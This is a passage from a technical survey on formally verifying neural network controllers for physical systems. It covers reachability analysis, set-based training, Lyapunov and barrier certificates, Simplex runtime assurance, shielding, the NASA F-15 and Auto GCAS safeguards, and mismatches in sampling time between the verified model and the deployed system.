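The same group's other approach, FABRIC, shortens the run that a verifier has to follow. It works forward from the starting states and backward from the end, and checks the two results where they meet (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*). To prove that the loop avoids a danger, FABRIC computes a set that contains every state from which the danger is possible, and shows that the forward set lies outside it. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, it computes a set of states from which success is certain, and shows that the forward set lies inside it. This second set has to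 be an under-approximation, because one wrongly included state could make the proof false.

Working backward through a network is hard, so FABRIC does it for only a few steps. On the unicycle benchmark, it takes 47 steps forward and 3 backward. With the largest of three controllers, FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the vehicle reaches its goal and 409 seconds to prove that it avoids the unsafe region. A purely forward analysis answered both questions in a single run of 2,928 seconds, 3.7 times as long as FABRIC's two proofs combined. With the two smaller controllers, forward analysis took just over twice as long as FABRIC. But FABRIC took several times longer than forward analysis on an easier benchmark, and up to twice as long on one involving the attitude of a rotating body.

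### Controllers trained for verification

An engineer who cannot improve the verifier can try to make the controller easier to verify. The competition's navigation benchmark tests this idea. A robot must drive around a square obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The benchmark includes two controllers of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, in which the algorithm learns from whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

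| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard algorithm in which one network, the actor, chooses commands and a second, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. The set-based version surrounds each observed state with a small box that contains every possible measurement error, then passes the box through the actor as a zonotope to get an enclosure of all the commands that could result. The actor's score rises with the estimated reward at the centre of this enclosure and falls as the enclosure widens.

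A narrower set of commands adds less to the reachable set at each step, so errors compound less. But a controller that ignores its input has the narrowest set and cannot steer, so training has to balance narrowing the commands against steering well. Wendl and colleagues found that the version with the strongest guarantees under large errors made a quadrotor climb to its target more slowly.

Set-trained controllers could be verified for measurement errors up to nine times larger than other controllers tolerated. The comparison included adversarial training, which trains the network on individual inputs that an attack algorithm has chosen to mislead it. The adversarially trained controllers resisted the attack used in their training, but their guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than that of standard controllers.

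The Munich group that invented this training also develops CORA, a verifier that uses zonotopes, as the training does. This match is unlikely to fully explain the set-trained controller's advantage, given the other tools' results. In the group's own tests, NNV, which uses star sets, could verify only the set-trained controller, though it took 1,903 seconds. The faster version of the method increased training time by 58% to 85%. A version that also passes sets through the critic took four to five times as long as standard training.

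Set-based training does not produce a proof by itself, so someone still has to run the verifier. No current tool can verify controllers for the simulated walking and hopping robots that are popular in reinforcement learning, so Wendl and colleagues could only test their controller for one of these robots against attacks.

### Repair after a failed proof

When verification fails, an engineer can retrain the controller, but retraining may cause new faults elsewhere. Blocking the last command before the accident is often too late, since a car may already be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed analysis to find where to intervene.

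Their method, ReachECO, runs a forward reachability analysis until it finds a set of states that can become unsafe. It then looks for a different command that would keep that set safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence of two commands, then three, and so on. Repairs for different failures may require different commands in the same situation, so a solver searches for one controller that satisfies them all and stays close to the original. After each repair, the analysis resumes from the earliest step that the change affects.

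The controllers in these experiments are logic circuits rather than ordinary neural networks, though gradient descent trains them in a similar way. Each circuit divides the state space into a finite number of cells and gives one fixed command in each. This makes verification easier, because there is no range of commands to bound within a cell. It also means that a repair can change one cell and leave the others exactly as they were.

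One of these controllers steered a car through 1,000 simulated runs without an accident, yet the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the simulations missed a rare fault or the enclosure was too wide, but the proof for the repaired controller holds either way.

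ReachECO also repaired three controllers for spacecraft docking. In the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. These repairs leave the competition's docking problem unsolved, because that problem concerns a particular conventional network with 512 hidden units. So far the method has worked only on systems with few state variables, and the search needs a lot of computation when the repair has to be made many steps before the accident.

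For adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers that Kresse and colleagues had trained, raising the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. It verified and repaired them in about 19 seconds per controller, using only the information that a collision is unsafe and that full braking is an option. In each case, the enclosure eventually stopped growing because every state possible at the next step already lay inside it. The car could therefore never leave the enclosure, so the proof holds without a time limit.

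## Can safety or stability be proved for all time?

Some small systems can be proved safe or stable for all time. The cruise-control analysis had to follow the car's motion forward until it reached a set of states that the car could never leave. A certificate is a function that describes such a set directly, so the verifier only has to check one condition at every state in a region.

### One step instead of many

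In the earlier loop, the network outputs u = −x and every step halves x. Let V(x) = x². After one step, V is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a quarter of its previous value. This holds for every x, so V shrinks by the same factor at each later step and x converges to zero. The verifier computes only one step, so no error builds up.

This is Lyapunov's method for a loop that moves in steps. The engineer chooses a box of states around the target and a threshold ρ. Let S be the set of states in the box where V is below ρ. The certificate is valid if

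- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in S;
- from every state in S, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ) times the present one, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1;
- from every state in S, the next state lies in the box.

The second and third conditions ensure that the next state is also in S, so they apply again at every step. V therefore shrinks towards zero, and every motion that starts in S converges to the target. The region of attraction is the full set of starting states from which this happens, and S is a part of it for which the engineer can prove convergence.

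A barrier function h can prove that a system stays safe without proving that it converges. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and wherever h is at least zero, its rate of change must be at least −αh for some fixed α > 0. If the system starts in a safe state, h then stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative. Suppose a controller directly sets the speed at which a cart approaches a wall, and h is the distance to the wall in metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the cart may approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 metres away but only 0.5 m/s from 1 metre, so it never hits the wall. A car cannot change its speed instantly, so its barrier function must also depend on its speed.

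A contraction metric proves that any two motions approach each other. For the plant x' = −x + r(t), the difference d between two motions obeys d' = −d, whatever the signal r is. In general, the metric is a positive definite matrix M(x) that defines how to measure distance near x. The condition is that

MJ + JᵀM + M' + 2cM

is never positive in any direction. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the closed loop's equations, and M' is the rate at which M changes along the motion. Distances between neighbouring states then shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct). The distance between two states farther apart is a sum of such small distances along a path, so it shrinks too, provided the path stays in the region where the condition holds. This is useful for following a moving reference, where there is no fixed target for a Lyapunov function.

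### Training the controller and the certificate together

Nobody can derive V by hand for a controller with thousands of weights. Researchers therefore make V a second network, or a quadratic function with adjustable coefficients, and train it together with the controller. The usual procedure is counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Training adjusts the controller and V until the conditions hold at every state in the training data.
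2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates them.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and training resumes. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

Suppose the plant is x' = x³ + u, the controller is u = −kx and the region runs from −2 to 2. With V = x², the rate of change is V' = 2x²(x² − k), so V falls at every nonzero x where x² is below k. The training data contain x = 0.5 and x = 1, and training stops at k = 2. The verifier finds a counterexample at x = 1.5, where x² is 2.25. Training raises k to 3, and the verifier finds another at x = 1.8, where x² is 3.24. Training then raises k to 5, which leaves no counterexamples because x² never exceeds 4 in the region. With networks, a correction at one state can cause a violation at another, so the procedure may never finish.

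*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising this approach in 2019. Their verifier was dReal, an SMT solver. SMT solvers are programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution, and dReal handles formulas with sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions of real numbers. The engineer uses it to search for a state where V fails to decrease. If dReal reports that no such state exists, that result is a proof. If it returns a state, that state may only come close to violating the condition, because dReal works with a small tolerance.

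The tolerance causes trouble near the target, where V and its rate of change both approach zero, so engineers often treat a small neighbourhood of the target separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a neural controller that holds an iron ball in the air at a chosen height. dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions for the larger region. Close to the target, the classical linear test was enough, because every eigenvalue of the closed loop had a real part of −7.48 or less, which means that small deviations die away.

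SMT solvers become slow when the formula contains a plant, a controller and a Lyapunov network nested inside one another. Yang, Dai and colleagues therefore took the solver out of the training loop in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). They searched for counterexamples by starting at many states and following the slope of the violation uphill, which takes little compute but can miss some. They ran α,β-CROWN once to get the proof, and only after this search found no counterexamples.

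The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how α,β-CROWN does this. The user writes the plant, the controller and V as a single program that computes how much V changes in one step. α,β-CROWN then applies branch and bound to this program, as it does to a network alone. For plants that move continuously, it adds the steps that calculate V's derivatives to the program and bounds the derivatives too. Engineers with a dReal script can run it on α,β-CROWN by changing one line.

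The verifier takes boxes as input, but S usually has a curved edge. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box, then took the largest set of the form "V below a threshold" that fitted inside. But a box may have corners from which no controller can recover, which makes the requirement impossible to meet even if a good certificate exists for the middle. Yang and colleagues instead had the verifier prove that every state in the box either meets the conditions or has V of at least ρ. For a model quadrotor, training always left counterexamples under the old requirement but succeeded under the new one.

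The new condition also lets S reach the sides of the box. In one example, each step shrinks both coordinates of a point in a square by 10%, and V is the squared distance from the centre. The old method certifies the largest circle in the square, which covers 79% of the square, and the new one certifies the whole square.

### How large are the proved regions?

Training on counterexamples removes violations at single states, but the resulting networks may still have loose bounds, in which case the final proof takes hours. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained on the bounds instead. They divided the region into boxes, used the verifier's method to bound the worst violation in each, and adjusted the weights to lower those bounds. They split boxes that stayed inconclusive. For one quadrotor, the number of boxes grew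 from 46,336 to 29 million. The final verification started from these boxes.

The table compares the two methods. Each percentage is the proved region's share of the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues considered. The times cover only the final verification.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42% in 33 s | 88% in 1.8 s |
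| Vehicle following a path, large steering range | 2 | 51% in 39 s | 58% in 3 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 27% in 94 s | 52% in 5 s |
| Rod on a cart | 4 | Not reported | 8% in 3 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.06% in 1.1 hours | 1% in 49 s |
| Quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | 0.0007% in 8.9 hours | 0.1% in 0.8 hours |

Volumes exaggerate the decline, because small reductions in each of many dimensions multiply. Shrinking the sides of a six-dimensional box to 46% of their length leaves only 1% of its volume. Still, the proof for the last quadrotor required α,β-CROWN to examine 2.7 billion boxes. Without the boxes from training, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours. This system has eight variables, four for the aircraft's state and four for the error in the estimate of that state, because the controller receives only six distance readings and a second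 network has to estimate the state.

A mistake in the verification code can also produce a false certificate. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier program had skipped part of the region when checking a model of a vertical take-off aircraft. After they corrected the program, the earlier training method no longer worked on that aircraft. Shi and colleagues later certified a controller for it in a region covering slightly less than 1% of the box.

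The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in the annual verification competition tests a related stability condition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team improved its verifier in 2025 by using already computed bounds to cut away the parts of a box that cannot contain a violation. On neural Lyapunov functions, this more than halved both the problem size and the running time.

Two 2026 papers extend these methods. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* allows for disturbances up to a limit that depends on the state, and tests the method on six systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* enlarges the proved region after training, without changing the controller.

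In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) proved contraction for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The proof covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, with tilts up to 22.5 degrees. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix, and the contraction condition must hold for every matrix within those limits. Checking every combination of limits would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, but a theorem from the 1990s reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Training took 644 seconds and included the proof, because the condition holds once the training loss reaches zero.

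This proof covers a large region, but it does not show that the aircraft stays there. In simulation, some runs left the region, although they came back. The aircraft is guaranteed to follow a reference for ever only if it starts close enough to it that it cannot leave the region. For an aircraft hovering at the centre, the edge of the region is 0.39 radians of tilt away. The simplest bound in the paper divides this margin by √50 to give about 0.06, which allows a starting error of 6 centimetres or 3 degrees. A more careful calculation might allow a larger error. The controller's commands also have no upper limit, so they can exceed what real motors can deliver.

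### Networks that keep to proved rules

Another way to prove safety for all time is to start from an existing proof that doesn't involve a network. This proof shows that a control envelope is safe. A control envelope is a set of rules that specifies which commands are allowed in each state, without choosing among them. Researchers prove these envelopes safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, using the proof program KeYmaera X.

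Here is a simplified envelope for cruise control. A car approaches the one in front at v metres per second, and full braking lowers v by 5 m/s every second. To stop closing the gap, it needs v²/10 metres. The controller decides ten times a second, and the envelope permits any command that will leave enough room to brake at the next decision. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres. If the gap is 50 metres, it may coast, because 48 metres will remain. If the gap is 41 metres, coasting would leave only 39, so it must brake. A car that stays within the envelope always has room to brake, however long the journey.

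*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns such an envelope into a specification for a network. Its method, VerSAILLE, produces a statement of the form "for every gap larger than v²/10, the envelope permits the network's command", which concerns a single pass through the network. If a verifier proves this statement, the network issues only commands that the original proof already allows, so that proof also covers the network, with no time limit.

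Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the term v²/10 directly. A second method, Mosaic, encloses the curve between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. Any counterexample might be an artefact of this approximation, but a ReLU network is a linear formula near a given input, so an SMT solver can check the exact condition there.

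Teuber and colleagues tested networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with 270 ReLUs. They used an envelope from earlier work and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. The analysis covered height differences up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet. They proved that the networks' next advice was safe if the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. After the other six advisories, the networks could give unsafe advice. In one case, a pilot who is already climbing is told to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

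The proofs do not cover the advice "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, the researchers found counterexamples even for the two safe cases. Still, the reachability proofs for similar networks covered only ten seconds.

A network trained to steer an airship in changing wind performed very well in trials, but analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because some unlikely gusts could make it fail.

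VerSAILLE needs an existing envelope, so it works best where control engineers already understand the problem. An envelope may also forbid harmless commands, so a network that violates it is not necessarily dangerous, though the near collision above was real within the model.

### A drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood rises too high. A network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, uses the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight to choose a dose every 12 hours.

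In their model, the concentration from each dose rises to a peak and then falls. The safety condition is that the present concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the limit. For example, if the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. By the time of the next dose, the concentration from every earlier dose is past its peak and falling, so applying the same condition to each new dose keeps the total within the limit for any number of doses.

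The proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) verified this argument, which holds for any dosing rule that meets the condition and never gives a negative dose. Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, checked the network for temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, ages from 18 to 89 and similar ranges for the other inputs. Within 1% of the concentration limit, it checked only that the dose was below a tiny value that the proof treats as zero. The Vehicle language connected the two parts. Rocq accepted Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the proof.

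The theorem is about a simplified patient whose body is a single compartment and who takes the drug by mouth, but hospitals normally treat severe infections by giving vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The engineer also has to supply the rates at which the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, and a patient with different rates needs a new check. Although the first dose accounts for any vancomycin already in the blood, the theorem's running total leaves it out. The same argument could probably be extended to include it.

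The proof rules out an overdose in this model, but it does not show that the treatment works. A network that gave almost no vancomycin would pass the same check. Sirman and colleagues built their network to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it doses patients.

### When the search for a certificate fails

None of the learned certificates above has more than ten state variables. As with a network's inputs, each extra variable can double the number of boxes, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* warns that verification can become intractable as the dimension grows. Shi and colleagues add that the final proof can fail even after training on the bounds. Envelopes avoid the search for a certificate, but a person has to find and prove the envelope instead.

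If the search for a certificate fails, the controller may still be stable. Consider a loop with two state variables that moves at each step from (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y). It is stable because y halves at every step and x also converges to zero. But V = x² + y² fails as a certificate, because when the loop moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), V rises from 1 to 4.25. The function V = x² + 20y² works, because it decreases at every step except at the target, (0, 0).

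The state (0, 1) therefore rules out the first function but not the controller. When a search over networks ends without a certificate, the engineer often cannot tell whether V has the wrong shape, the bounds are too loose or the controller is unstable.

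## Can a conventional safeguard vouch for an unverified controller?

An engineer who cannot prove anything about a network can still use it if a small verified component overrides it before a bad command does harm. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The proof covers the safeguard and the plant, so the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such safeguards where complete verification of a realistic learned system is infeasible. They do not improve the network's performance, so a car with a poor network may stay safe but never reach its destination.

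### Simplex

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out in a 2001 paper. Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A short verified program then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

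A control computer usually cannot check a command in this way, because nobody knows which command is correct. But it can check whether the command would leave the plant in a state from which a simpler controller can still recover. Simplex therefore consists of a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

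Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on critical systems and to replace controllers while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). That paper applies Simplex to two systems with learned components. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) credits Phan and colleagues with the version for neural networks.

The high-performance controller can remain unverified, but Sha requires proof that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the monitor or the safe controller. The safe controller must also be proven to run on time, always, and to work correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. Finally, a control engineer must prove that the monitor switches to the safe controller early enough for it to succeed.

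Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747. The secondary controller is trusted largely because those laws had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary one can stabilise.

Simplex also avoids a weakness of majority voting among several versions of a program, which can all fail on the same input. Foo, summarizing the 2001 paper in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reports Sha's finding that dividing a budget among diverse versions can make a system more or less reliable. A simple, reliable core that performs the critical functions matters more.

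### When must the monitor brake?

In a simple example, a network drives a car at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle. A monitor checks the speed and the gap every 0.1 seconds. Between checks the network can do anything, at worst accelerating at 3 m/s². The backup is full braking at 6 m/s².

Let v be the speed, T the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration and b the braking. If the monitor does not intervene now, the car may need this much room:

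d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms give the 2.0 metres the car may cover before the next check. By then its speed may be 20.3 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 20.3²/12 = 34.3 metres. The total is about 36.4 metres, so the monitor must brake at the first check where the gap is that size or smaller.

The proof requires no assumptions about the network. If the gap is larger than d at one check, the car still has room to stop at the next, whatever the network does in between. The same argument applies at every later check, so a car that starts with room to stop never hits the obstacle.

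It does depend on the plant, however. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 20.3 m/s takes 68.7 metres and d rises to about 70.7 metres. A monitor that still uses 36.4 metres may start braking with only 34.3 metres left, and the car then hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 52 km/h, even though the monitor's program is as correct as before. The rule also assumes that the brakes respond at once, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would add another 4 metres to d.

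This rule resembles the cruise-control envelope in the previous section. VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues' method, shows before the journey that a network will stay inside an envelope. A monitor enforces the envelope during the journey, so it works even for networks that would fail VerSAILLE's check or are too large for it to check.

### Smaller corrections

Simplex replaces the network's command completely, but a safety filter changes it as little as possible. The filter uses a barrier function h, as in the previous section, and at each moment it solves a small optimisation problem:

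minimise (u − u_net)², subject to h' ≥ −αh

Here u_net is the network's command and u is the command that reaches the plant. The cart in the earlier example is allowed to approach the wall at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away, so the filter leaves a command of 4 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 7 m/s to 5 m/s. For many vehicles and robots the constraint is linear in u, and a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

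For the car, a suitable h is the gap minus v²/12, which is the distance left after the car brakes fully to a stop. Suppose the gap is 35.8 metres and the network commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². The Simplex monitor would brake at 6 m/s². A filter that only requires h to stay at or above zero until the next check would allow an acceleration of 1.37 m/s², but the car would then have to brake fully a tenth of a second later. If the filter also limits how quickly h may shrink, it intervenes earlier and more gently.

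The engineer must prove that in every state where h is at least zero, the actuators can deliver some command that meets the condition. The proof fails on the wet road because the condition may require braking at 6 m/s² when the car can manage only 3. The proof also requires a correct model of how the command changes h, but it doesn't depend on the network or its training.

Shielding is a related technique for reinforcement learning. A shield monitors or corrects actions to enforce a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time (*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, 2026). One such rule is "the robot never runs out of power away from its charger". An algorithm computes the shield from a finite model of the robot and its surroundings.

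Suppose that each minute the robot can move one cell towards the charger, move one cell away or wait, and that each action uses one or two units of power. The algorithm first marks every state in which the robot has run out of power away from the charger. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. A state is left unmarked exactly when the battery holds at least two units for every cell between the robot and the charger. With seven units and two cells to go, the robot is allowed to wait, since at least five units will remain and it needs four. It is not allowed to move away, because it could then have five units left at a distance of three cells, where it needs six.

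With the shield in place from the start, the robot can learn by trial and error without breaking the rule. The algorithm's result proves this, provided that the model includes everything the real robot might do. If a steep ramp uses three units and the model doesn't include that possibility, the guarantee no longer holds. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so such shields suit small or heavily simplified models.

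### Ovaska's hybrids

Seppo Ovaska and his colleagues had been cataloguing combinations of soft and hard computing since 2002, and by 2006 they distinguished 12 core structures and six supplementary ones. *Computationally Intelligent Hybrid Systems* (Ovaska, 2004) names the core structures. In one, soft and hard computing are isolated from each other, and in another they work in parallel. The other ten come in pairs, because either kind may give feedback to the other, precede it in a cascade, design it, augment it or assist it.

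Judging by these names, Simplex is closest to the parallel structure. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) also describe their "Safety" and "Learned" controllers as operating in parallel, with a rule-based switch that selects one of their actions. A safety filter fits the cascade better, since the network's command passes through a conventional calculation before reaching the plant.

But neither name specifies which component has final control. Two parallel controllers could also have their commands added together, in which case a bad command from the network would still reach the plant. Simplex achieves the predictability that Ovaska's group wanted, at least for safety, because the conventional component can always override the learned one.

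### A learning network in an F-15

In 2006, NASA tested a network under such a safeguard in a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help a pilot fly a damaged aircraft. The network added its commands to those of a conventional controller and kept learning in flight. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues report a Lyapunov proof, much like those for Lewis's robot arms, that the tracking error and the network's weights would stay bounded.

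The proof could not protect the aircraft against a computer fault. The flight control computers had fourfold redundancy, but the network ran on a single path. The engineers most feared a "hardover", a false command that rapidly drives a control surface to an extreme position and holds it there.

Their first monitor disconnected the network and returned to conventional control when the aircraft exceeded certain limits. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, the monitor reacted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. Like the car's monitor on a wet road, it intervened too late for the backup to help. In a similar test of the roll axis, the engineers considered the aircraft's response unacceptable, but the monitor did not react because the sideways acceleration never reached its limit.

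The engineers then built a "floating limiter", which watches the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the command can change freely within a narrow window, which slowly re-centres itself on the command. The network can therefore gradually build up a large correction for a damaged aircraft. If the command moves too fast, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter slows it and eventually disconnects the network. A command that crosses a wider, fixed boundary disconnects the network immediately. With this limiter, the same hardover produced only about 2.3 g.

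NASA pilots then flew with simulated failures, such as a frozen tail surface. The engineers allowed only manoeuvres in which they expected structural loads to stay within 70% of the design limit. They had wanted to calculate these loads on board as a further monitor, but the flight computer had too little memory, and they later concluded that the calculation would not have been accurate enough anyway. A monitor has to be simple enough to verify and run, which limits the dangers it can detect.

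### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a successful runtime safeguard in aviation that supervises human pilots. It predicts a fighter's path from its position and compares the path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS can do this without a model of the pilot's mind, as Simplex can without a model of the network.

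In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, knew the F-16 would hit the ground within four seconds unless it pulled up. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system of that name with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the company repeated these figures in December 2026 when it announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. The US Navy plans to install the system on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

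Auto GCAS's test record is better evidence of its reliability than a count of rescues, which leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent. By late 2010 the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If these were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about one in 560, with 95% confidence. This falls far short of the strictest aviation targets, but Auto GCAS acts only when the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash, so even an imperfect system saves lives. A monitor that is the only protection against a faulty network needs much stronger evidence.

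The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard practice for runtime assurance, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It describes how a monitor can bound the behaviour of a complex function, such as a neural network, by switching to a recovery function.

### What an override costs

A safeguard that must cover the worst case will sometimes intervene when the network is doing nothing wrong. For example, if the car's monitor always assumed a wet road, it would be safe in either weather. But on a dry road at 20 m/s, it would brake when the gap fell to 70.7 metres, almost twice the distance the car needs.

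Fighter pilots raised a similar objection to Auto GCAS. They did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. The designers therefore gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. It intervenes only at the last moment so that pilots can still fly low and in close formation. The first rescue, weeks after the system entered service, changed many pilots' minds.

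The monitor can wait until the last moment only if its prediction is accurate. If the car could measure the grip of the road, its monitor could use the shorter distance on dry days. The engineer also has to decide when the network gets control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the monitor return control once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor returned it as soon as the gap exceeded the braking distance, the car could alternate between braking and accelerating several times a second. Requiring a somewhat larger gap before returning control prevents this.

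### Recovery and shared sensors

The backup must also work from every state in which the monitor may switch to it, which is a harder condition to meet. With the upright rod and weak motor, if the monitor switches only once the rod leans 31 degrees, the backup cannot stop the rod from falling.

Engineers can answer this objection with the methods from earlier sections. Because the backup is a simple controller, they can usually find a Lyapunov function for it and prove a region from which it recovers. The monitor must switch to the backup while the plant is still inside that region, with a margin for how far the plant can move between two checks. A weaker motor makes this region smaller, and even a highly capable network must keep the plant inside it.

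A conventional safeguard gives less complete assurance when several machines share a space. A car that brakes hard to avoid an obstacle may cause the car behind to hit it, even if both have working monitors. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* notes that safety in such systems also depends on how the independent controllers interact, which is much harder to analyse.

A monitor may also share a fault with the network it supervises. If both use the same distance sensor, and the sensor reports 60 metres when the gap is 30, the network keeps driving and the monitor does not intervene. *GURU* (2026) cites a similar concern about digital controls in nuclear power stations, where a software fault appears in every identical copy at once. The established defence there is to use different designs, which for the car would mean giving the monitor its own sensor of another type. Auto GCAS is independent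 of the pilot in this way because it relies on satellite positioning and a stored map, so it can act when the pilot sees nothing.

The engineer can also allow for sensor errors in the switching rule. If the true gap may be 2 metres shorter than the reading and the true speed 0.5 m/s higher, the monitor must brake at 40.1 metres instead of 36.4. This restores the proof as long as the errors stay within those limits. Engineers can measure such limits for a distance sensor, but it is much less clear what the limit would be for a camera system that overlooks the obstacle.

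## Does the proof hold for the system that is deployed?

A proof about a neural controller holds for the deployed machine only if the machine matches the model in its physics, timing and arithmetic, and the verifier's result is correct. Researchers have found failures of each kind, most of which have at least a partial remedy.

### One pendulum, two verdicts

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, four tools analysed a network that controls a pendulum. The rod starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright and may be moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, it must be within 1 radian of upright, on the same side. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the network meets this requirement, in about four seconds or less. The fourth tool, immrax, found that it does not. When the rod starts at the largest angle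 and speed, it does not come within 1 radian in time.

Both verdicts are right, because the tools analysed different control loops. The first three modelled a network that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. immrax cannot model this sampling, so it treated the network as reacting continuously.

A simpler loop shows how this can change the answer. Suppose the plant is x' = u, the controller is u = −2x, and x must fall from 1 to 0.3 or less within half a second. If the controller reacts continuously, x is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 at the deadline, so the specification is false. If it reads x every 0.25 seconds and holds its command between readings, it applies u = −2 for the first quarter of a second, which brings x down to 0.5. It then applies u = −1, which brings x down to 0.25, so the specification is true. The held command is stronger than the continuous one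 because it is based on an earlier, larger value of x. The pendulum's controller probably gains its extra speed in a similar way.

Holding the command for longer can also make the loop unstable. If the controller reads x every 1.5 seconds, x goes from 1 to −2 and then to 4. A proof for one timing therefore does not cover another.

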